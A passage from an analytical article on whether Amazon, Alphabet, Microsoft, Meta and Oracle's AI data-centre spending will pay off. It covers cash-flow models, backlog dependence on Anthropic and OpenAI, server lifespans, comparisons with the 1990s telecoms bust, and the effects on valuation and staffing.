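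Amazon spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025, and its operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion over the following year. As a rough check, that is $32 for each $100 spent, slightly more than in the model. But some of the increase came from retail and advertising, which would have grown anyway.

Revenue from AI itself was still small at the start of 2026. At AWS it was running at just over $15 billion a year in the first quarter, according to Jassy's letter. In the model, the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025 would have to bring in $38 billion of cash a year. But much of the equipment it bought was not yet running or was not for AI, and AWS's total annualized revenue rose by about $34 billion over the next two quarters. That growth supports Jassy's argument, although AWS has to pay for electricity and staff out of the new revenue before any of it becomes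 free cash flow.

The four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. To earn the model's 20% return on that, they would need to increase their annual operating cash flow by about $220 billion, or nearly a third. They would then need a further increase to pay for 2027's spending.

### How much of the demand comes from two customers

Jassy wrote in his letter that customers had already committed to use a substantial part of the capacity AWS was buying in 2026. Such commitments make up the contracted backlog, which totals $2.5 trillion across Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. About 40% of it, or $998 billion, comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's December report, as summarised by 金融界.

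The report's summary doesn't divide that figure between the four suppliers, but published contracts give an approximate split. The amounts for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are based on a tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), and the amount for Alphabet is Anthropic's minimum payment to Google.

| $ billion | Backlog | Contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI | Share |
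|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 568 | 121 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 677 | 295 | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | 300 | 45% |
| **Total** | **2,487** | **964** | **39%** |

The shares are approximate because some contracts have no published details and customers may already have paid part of others. But the total is close to S&P's. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of the total, so its ability to pay matters more than Anthropic's.

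In April, Jassy described AWS's backlog as "not just one customer or two customers", according to MarketBeat. The backlog was then $364 billion, before a large new contract with Anthropic. If that figure included all of OpenAI's contract, other customers accounted for about $226 billion of it. By September, their contracts had grown to about $330 billion. So AWS has substantial demand from customers other than OpenAI. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that AWS's capacity is sold out into 2028.

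### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. These figures come from Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

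Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that computing cost 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Long-term contracts should lower the price, but they oblige Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't need the capacity.

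Anthropic's third-quarter net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This loss is a poor measure of its ability to pay, because most of it was non-operating. Anthropic also had a net loss of about $80 billion in the first half, because its rising share value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its cash flow for those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

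Anthropic has agreed to pay three of the cloud companies minimum amounts, which Sean (2026) lists in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

| | Minimum ($ billion) | Period | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |

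A later version of the prospectus, dated 10 November, raised the total from $276.2 billion to $278.5 billion. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach, and it can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its other contracts are larger, bringing its total purchase commitments and leases to $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or is in contracts that can be ended early.

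Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that nearly all the shares on offer were new ones sold by the company. Together, its September holdings and the money raised are roughly three times what it owes over the year, before counting any revenue.

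The later years are less certain, because Anthropic's own customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future services by June. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The cloud companies can count Anthropic's commitments as firm backlog, but Anthropic will have to pay most of them from sales it has not yet made.

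### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to $10.0 billion in the third, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that the loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay and differs from the cash OpenAI used.

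OpenAI's losses fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its adjusted costs rose by about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while its revenue grew twice as fast. If both growth rates continued, OpenAI would break even in about a year, with revenue of around $50 billion a quarter. That would require revenue to grow fivefold in a year, which few companies of any size have done, although Anthropic's has just grown twelvefold.

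OpenAI's revenue is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's lead may be smaller than it appears.

The size of OpenAI's commitments is the bigger problem. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts, most without published cancellation terms. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. OpenAI cannot pay all its suppliers from its current revenue, but it has time to grow because Oracle will deliver the capacity gradually.

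For now, investors make up the difference. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until at least 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The cloud companies therefore rely on capital markets to fund both their own construction and OpenAI, the customer that will use much of what they build.

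Stock markets already react to this dependence. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated in September. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% during the day and CoreWeave's fell 8%. The gap between the revenue figures came from different ways of counting sales through partners, not from a loss of customers.

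Today's free cash flow depends much less on the two AI developers than the backlog does. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft's operating cash flow over the latest four quarters was $196 billion, so it would keep most of that even if it lost OpenAI's payments at their 2025 level. The danger is that Microsoft and the others are building in expectation of payments many times larger.

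### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. Some of the money these AI developers spend on computing power therefore came from the companies that sell it to them.

Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, which then spends the money on AWS. Amazon ends up with the cash it started with, less the cost of providing the service. But its free cash flow is higher, because that figure includes Anthropic's payment and leaves out the investment. AWS also reports $5 billion more revenue, which looks like outside demand.

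Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out how much money is involved:

- **Google** bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions.
- **Amazon** bought about $5 billion under an April agreement and may provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic's computing capacity reaches agreed milestones.

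Google and Amazon could therefore supply $50 billion under these agreements, about 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic must pay them. That is enough to make the backlog look better than it is, but Anthropic has to get most of the money from its customers or other investors. It already has far more cash than Google and Amazon have promised.

The larger problem is that a supplier's losses would come at the same time. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Amazon could lose payments for data centres it had already built, the value of its stake could collapse, and it could have trouble recovering its $6.2 billion of older loans to the company. It would also have to find other tenants when demand for AI computing was probably weak everywhere. A landlord that had not invested in Anthropic or lent it money would lose only the rent and have an empty building to fill.

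### How long the servers last

Even a customer that pays in full may not make a data centre profitable if its chips wear out or become obsolete too soon. The companies have each chosen a useful life for servers, over which they spread the cost in their accounts:

- **Alphabet** generally uses six years, and between seven and 40 for data centres, according to Fitzgerald.
- **Amazon** uses five to six years. At the start of 2025 it cut the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.
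- **Meta** went the other way at the same time, from five years to five and a half.
- **Microsoft** adopted six years in mid-2022.
- **Oracle** adopted six years in mid-2024.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that these useful lives were too long. He said two to three years would be more realistic because Nvidia releases better chips so often. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

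How long a server earns money affects free cash flow, but the accounting choice does not. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre with a limited power supply may earn more by replacing an old chip that still works.

However, old chips can do less demanding jobs after companies stop using them to train the newest AI models. Oracle has re-rented older chips at higher prices, which supports this, but it did so during a shortage. Customers will rent almost anything that works when computing is scarce, so those prices are weak evidence of what a four-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

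If servers earn money for four years instead of six, the model changes as follows:

| | Six years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Total cash from $100 of capex | $180 | $120 |
| Yearly return | 20% | 8% |
| Cash in as a share of capex, 20% growth | 100% | 78% |
| Cash in as a share of capex, 70% growth | 41% | 38% |

The shorter life removes more than half of the return, leaving little reward for the risk. To earn 20% again, each $100 spent would have to bring in about $39 a year instead of $30. Yet at 70% growth, free cash flow hardly changes, because most of the equipment is too new for its lifespan to matter. A company could therefore badly misjudge how long its chips will last and see almost no sign of it until its expansion slowed.

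The model shortens the life of every asset, which understates returns because data centre buildings, about a third of Alphabet's technical spending, can house several generations of servers. It also assumes that each server earns the same amount every year, which overstates returns because rental prices would normally fall as better chips arrive.

An industry source told 王 that revenue would have to cover running costs, interest, depreciation and the next round of hardware. If servers last four years instead of six, companies will need that hardware two years sooner.

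### When free cash flow should recover

Forecasters pushed back the expected recovery during 2026. In May, analysts expected the four companies' cash generation to improve in 2027 as AI spending led to more revenue. By December, they expected negative free cash flow at the five companies through fiscal 2028. S&P Global Ratings expects its group of six to recover by 2029.

The forecasts cover different groups of companies, and the May view was consistent with cash flow that improved in 2027 but stayed negative. Even an improvement now looks unlikely, because the four generated about $2 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 and Brill forecasts about minus $200 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027.

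Higher spending explains most of the delay. After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to their three-year capex forecasts. In the model, that spending would bring in only $57 billion within the three years if the companies spread it evenly. Analysts raised their forecasts of operating cash flow by more than $57 billion, so they became more optimistic about the companies' operations even as they forecast a later recovery in free cash flow.

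Free cash flow can recover only if capex grows more slowly, and the companies do not plan slower growth for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, at least 35% more than in 2026. Analysts expect growth to slow later. They forecast that the five companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which implies average growth of 20% a year from about $777 billion in 2026.

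In the model, that is exactly the growth rate at which a six-year investment eventually pays for itself. The next table shows how long that takes. It gives cash inflow as a share of capex, starting from a year in which capex has been growing by 70%.

| Years after the slowdown | Growth slows to 20%, six-year life | Growth stops, six-year life | Growth stops, four-year life | Growth stops, three-year life |
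|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| 1 | 58% | 70% | 64% | 58% |
| 2 | 72% | 98% | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 83% | 124% | 108% | 90% |
| Eventually | 100% | 180% | 120% | 90% |

If capex stops growing, the cash from good investments covers it after a little more than two years. If capex keeps growing by 20% a year, this takes about six years. The companies should recover sooner than in the model because search advertising, Office subscriptions and Amazon's shops also bring in cash. They could plausibly recover by 2029 if spending levels off soon after 2027, but that would be much harder if they raise it sharply again in 2028.

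Construction delays could also push the date back. If each investment started earning two years after the purchase instead of one, its return would fall from 20% to about 15%. At 70% growth, incoming cash would cover only 24% of capex. During a boom, a one-year delay reduces free cash flow far more than cutting the servers' life from six years to four, but it reduces the return much less. Late deliveries, like those Microsoft reported in October, can make sound investments look poor for a while.

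The difference between good and bad investments is easier to see once growth slows. If capex stopped growing after 2027, cash from six-year investments would cover 98% of capex by 2029, compared with 78% for the loss-making three-year ones. At 2027's expected spending of $1 trillion, the gap would be about $200 billion a year.

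## From asset-light companies to infrastructure investors

Whether or not the spending pays off, it has already made these companies more capital-intensive, meaning that capex takes up a larger share of their revenue. In 2015 Amazon and Oracle each spent about 4% of revenue on property and equipment. Amazon spent 38% in the third quarter of 2026, and Oracle spent 83% over its last fiscal year.

| Capex as a share of revenue | 2015 | 2022 | Latest |
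|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4% | 11% | 38% |
| Alphabet | 13% | 11% | about 40% |
| Microsoft | 6% | 12% | 43% |
| Meta | 14% | 27% | 54% |
| Oracle | 4% | 11% | 83% |

The figures for 2015 and 2022 come from the companies' annual reports. The latest figures cover the third quarter of 2026, or the year to May for Oracle. Alphabet's latest figure is an estimate that assumes modest growth outside Search and Cloud. Amazon spent unusually heavily over the summer, and its share over twelve months was 26%. Microsoft's share would be 49% if it included finance leases.

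Oracle changed fastest. Its capex rose from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 66% in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (Jander, 2026). The full-year figure was 83%, so capex must have been about 96% of revenue in the second half. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* had already called capital intensity "previously unthinkable" when it was 57% at Oracle and 45% at Microsoft.

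Established capital-heavy businesses give a sense of scale. These figures are from 2024 annual reports:

| | Capex as a share of revenue | Property and equipment as a share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T (telecoms) | 17% | 33% |
| Duke Energy (electricity) | about 40% | about 66% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | 33% | 48% |

AT&T is typical of telecoms operators, which put 16% to 18% of revenue into capital spending, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX*. The paper argues that hyperscalers can comfortably afford their AI spending, since telecoms operators sustain theirs with hardly any growth. That argument is less reassuring now that all five hyperscalers spend more than twice as large a share of their latest revenue as AT&T does. S&P expects the five to spend 38% of revenue in 2026 as a whole (FI Desk, *Hyperscaler spending rings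 credit alarm bells*, 2026), which is close to Duke's share.

Duke can sustain that because regulators set its prices to let it recover its investment from customers over several decades. Cloud companies have no such arrangement, and most of what they buy wears out much sooner than a power line.

The balance sheets have changed more slowly:

| Property and equipment as a share of total assets | 2015 | 2022 | More recent |
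|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 40% | 41% (June 2026) |
| Alphabet | 20% | 31% | 38% (December 2024) |
| Microsoft | 8% | 20% | 33% (June 2025) |
| Meta | 12% | 43% | 44% (December 2024) |
| Oracle | 3% | 9% | 26% (May 2025) |

Only Amazon's figure in the last column includes spending from 2026, so the other companies' current shares are probably higher. Amazon's share looks stable only because its other investments have gained so much value. In the first half of 2026, its property and equipment grew from $357 billion to $446 billion, but its "other assets", which include its stake in Anthropic, more than doubled to $284 billion. Without those other assets, property and equipment would be 55% of the total.

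### Capex has run far ahead of depreciation

S&P Global Market Intelligence expects capital spending by the large US companies in the S&P 500 to reach 206% of their depreciation, a level not seen since the 1980s, 金融界 reports. S&P Global had found in an earlier edition of its analysis that the ratio was already above its peaks in the dot-com era and around the 2008 financial crisis.

Depreciation roughly measures how much equipment a company uses up in a year. When the ratio of capital spending to depreciation is 100%, the company is buying about as much equipment as it uses up, and at 206% it is buying about twice as much. If equipment lasts six years, the ratio settles at 100% when purchases stay the same every year, at about 180% when they grow by 20% a year, and at about 440% when they grow by 70% a year.

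A high ratio therefore shows that companies are expanding quickly, but not that they are wasting money. Rising prices also raise the ratio, because depreciation is based on what older equipment cost.

The five companies account for much of the increase. Their share of the S&P 500's capex rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was about 6.1 times its depreciation.

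The ratio also indicates higher future costs. If Alphabet held its capex at the third-quarter level and spent 65% of it on servers and networking equipment that last six years, depreciation on that equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter within six years, compared with total depreciation of $8.4 billion today. Revenue will have to grow a lot to keep profits where they are.

### The capital cycle

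Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that the build-out resembles the capital cycles of industries such as telecoms and chemicals. High returns attract investment, several companies expand at once, and together they build more than customers need. Prices then fall and returns are poor until companies stop building.

S&P Global divides the cycle into four phases:

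1. **Build:** companies invest more because new projects earn good returns.
2. **Stretch:** they keep investing even as borrowing becomes more expensive.
3. **Overshoot:** the next project no longer earns more than it costs to finance.
4. **Digest:** investment falls while demand catches up.

Prices can fall a long way in the third phase because most of the cost is fixed. Take the $100 investment that brings in $30 of cash a year for six years, and suppose the $30 is $40 of rent minus $10 for electricity and staff. If too many data centres open and rents fall by 40%, the owner collects $24 a year and keeps $14. Over six years that is $84, less than the $100 spent. But closing the data centre would give up the $14 a year, so the owner keeps it open, and the extra capacity keeps rents low.

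So far, the cloud companies' results look more like the first two phases. AWS's operating margin rose from 35% to 39% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Google Cloud's rose too. However, an overshoot is still possible, because the projects that turn a boom into a glut are the last to open.

### The telecoms boom and bust

The best-known recent example began with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened US phone markets to new competitors just as internet use was starting to grow rapidly. By common estimates, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion over the next five years in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, and borrowed most of the money.

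Many of them relied on a claim, popularised by the phone company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. This was still extraordinary growth, but far too little to fill the new cables. Better equipment was also multiplying the amount of data each strand of fibre could carry.

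By 2002, estimates of how much long-distance fibre was in use ranged from less than 3% to about 10%. A network running at 5% of capacity takes more than four years to fill even if traffic doubles every year. Prices collapsed, and companies could not pay their debts. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest US bankruptcy.

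That month Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told senators that the industry had nearly $1 trillion of debt and had lost about $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs. US operators roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003.

The cables still worked. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, and internet users got cheap capacity for years. Demand for the internet eventually grew as large as the optimists had hoped, but too late for the people who had financed the network.

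### How AI data centres compare with fibre

In both the telecoms boom and the AI boom, several competing companies built for the same expected customers. Once each had paid the high fixed costs of its equipment, it had reason to keep that equipment running even if it could charge customers very little. Telecoms equipment makers also lent customers money to buy their products, much as Amazon and Google now invest in their customer Anthropic.

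The companies investing in AI infrastructure are much richer than those behind the debt-funded dot-com boom. Large US companies held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, according to S&P figures in CFO Dive. They have been drawing down that cash since, and the contrast is weakening. Cingari reports that in February, Goldman Sachs estimated 2026 capex would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. In the third quarter, the four companies' capex was 115% of their operating cash flow.

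Moody's, a credit rating agency, thinks most of the technology giants can bear more debt. It expects more of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centres, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). Small cloud companies that depend on borrowed money are closer to Global Crossing's position than Microsoft is.

Customers are also using what the companies have built. Nearly all of Oracle's AI chips were in use over the summer, while most of the fibre laid in the 1990s had never carried data. Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027 and shortages of chips and electricity to slow construction. Slower construction makes a glut less likely, or at least delays it. But the shortages can also lead customers to reserve more capacity than they need for fear of missing out, which makes demand look stronger than it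 is.

The third difference is how long the equipment lasts. A reader commenting on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2025) estimated that AI assets lose around 20% of their value a year. If chips last five years and companies stopped buying them, about a fifth of capacity would disappear each year, so even a large glut could clear in two or three years. Fibre lasts for decades, so the glut of 2002 could end only when demand had grown enough to use the spare capacity.

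The chips' short life is a disadvantage for the companies' owners, though. An investor who bought unused fibre cheaply could wait for demand, but an idle chip will soon be obsolete. The buildings and their power connections would keep more of their value. According to the same comment, $2 trillion of added AI assets would cost the five companies $400 billion a year in depreciation, more than their combined profits in 2025. This is a fair indication of scale but not a forecast of losses, since the assets are supposed to bring in new revenue.

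How AI spending compares with earlier investment booms depends heavily on what is counted. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* found in late 2025 that AI spending was a smaller share of world output than earlier infrastructure booms, including railways and telecoms, which had reached 1.5% to 4.5%. The $777 billion analysts expect the five companies to spend in 2026 is about 0.6% or 0.7% of world output. But all US investment in technology equipment and software reached 4.4% of US output in 2025, nearly as high as at the dot-com peak, according to the reader's comment. Neither figure shows whether customers will pay enough for the new capacity.

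### The prisoner's dilemma

Leuz also suggested why well-informed companies might overbuild. He told the Financial Times that they "have to invest when their competition invests" and called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a large data centre. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in billions of dollars.

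| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| **A builds** | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns more by building whether or not B builds, because it takes B's customers if B holds back and avoids losing its own if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and earn $6 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each they would earn if both held back. They can't agree to build less, because competition law forbids rivals from limiting supply together.

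Company leaders talk about the danger of falling behind, but this is weak evidence for Leuz's view because they would talk the same way about an excellent investment. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon must invest to keep its lead, according to Wallstreetcn. Sundar Pichai has said that Alphabet's ability to invest and "stay at the frontier" puts it in a strong position.

The companies reply that they are meeting existing demand. Justin Post of Bank of America told the Financial Times that they were "all trying to catch up on demand right now". According to D'Innocenzio, Jassy said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it.

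If they are right, one cell of the table is wrong. Suppose the market is growing so fast that the two companies would each earn $12 billion if both built. Each would still build whatever the other did, but there would be no dilemma, because both would end up better off than if both had held back. Leuz and the companies therefore expect the same behaviour but disagree about how much the last data centres will earn.

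Sold-out capacity and signed contracts support the companies' case for spending over the next year or two. The evidence is weaker for later years because so much of the backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. Each cloud company also knows its own orders better than its rivals' plans. In the 1990s, telecoms companies saw real growth in traffic but mistakenly built as if each would win a large share of it.

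The reply applies more to Amazon, Microsoft and Google than to Meta, which has no cloud business. Fear of falling behind probably explains more of Meta's spending.

### How investors value the companies

Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities told Murugaboopathy and Dogra that AI is pushing these companies from the asset-light model towards a "hybrid model", in which software, advertising and cloud computing rely increasingly on physical infrastructure.

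A standard valuation formula shows why this matters even if profits grow just as fast as before:

**Value = profit × (1 − growth ÷ return on new investment) ÷ (required return − growth)**

Suppose a company earns $10 billion in profit, its profit grows by 5% a year, and its investors require a 9% return. To add $0.5 billion of profit next year, the company has to invest an amount that depends on how much each newly invested dollar earns.

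| Return on new investment | Must invest this year ($ billion) | Cash left for shareholders ($ billion) | Value of the company ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 225 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 188 |
| 8% | 6.3 | 3.8 | 94 |

With no growth, the company would be worth $111 billion. At a 20% return, growth still adds a great deal of value, though less than when it needed hardly any capital. At an 8% return, which is less than investors require, growth reduces the company's value. Those are roughly the returns in the earlier model if servers last six years and four years respectively, so the disputed lifespan of chips affects what the shares are worth.

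Investors had begun to worry by July, when all of the five except Alphabet had trailed the S&P 500 over the previous year, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. David Russell of the broker TradeStation told them that "companies exist to make money, not spend money". Freddy Lavric of Winthrop Capital Management was more patient and gave the companies two to three years to show that AI was improving revenue, margins and cash flow.

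Optimists can point to S&P Global's finding that, relative to earnings, hyperscaler shares look less expensive by historical standards than the rest of the S&P 500. But shares that look cheap relative to today's profit may not be cheap once depreciation rises to match capital spending.

Goldman Sachs argued in February that slower capex growth could lift the shares, because investors could then see where free cash flow would bottom out and go back to valuing the companies on earnings. Oracle's shares jumped in October when the company forecast lower capex, but the forecast reassured shareholders only briefly.

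Jassy is asking for more patience than Lavric would allow. He expects AWS to bring in more than $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From its current $184 billion, that requires growth of about 40% a year over five years or 18% over ten. AWS is growing at about the faster rate now. The slower rate is much easier to believe, but it would justify far less building in the next two years.

### Staff and shareholders

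The companies have almost stopped adding staff as they buy more equipment. MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 3Q25*, which covers 25 large internet and cloud companies, found that they owned an average of $268,000 of property and equipment per employee in the third quarter of 2025. Meta owned more than $2 million per employee. By the end of that year, according to MTN Consulting, the group's workforce had stopped growing, after growing 7% a year over the previous six years, while capex rose by 65%.

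Most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery. Its property and equipment grew by 25% in the first half of 2026 while its workforce grew by 1%, which raised property and equipment per employee from about $227,000 to $280,000.

The Financial Times presented job cuts as a trade-off of heavy capital spending. Payroll and data centres draw on the same cash, but Meta's layoffs save far too little to fund its build-out. The companies may also need fewer people because AI tools do some of the work, or because they hired too many earlier, and workforce totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

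Employees who receive part of their pay in shares also carry some of the investment risk. If the data centres earn less than expected, those shares will lose value while the employer is looking for savings.

Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta still generated enough free cash flow to cover their dividends and buybacks in their latest full fiscal years before July 2026, but only Microsoft did so in the third quarter.

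If new data centres earn 20% a year, shareholders gain by leaving their money in the company, since few could earn that much elsewhere. If the data centres earn 8%, shareholders would be better off with the cash. A dividend lets each shareholder decide where to invest next, while capex leaves the decision to managers. Shareholders who disagree can sell, but at Meta they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg.
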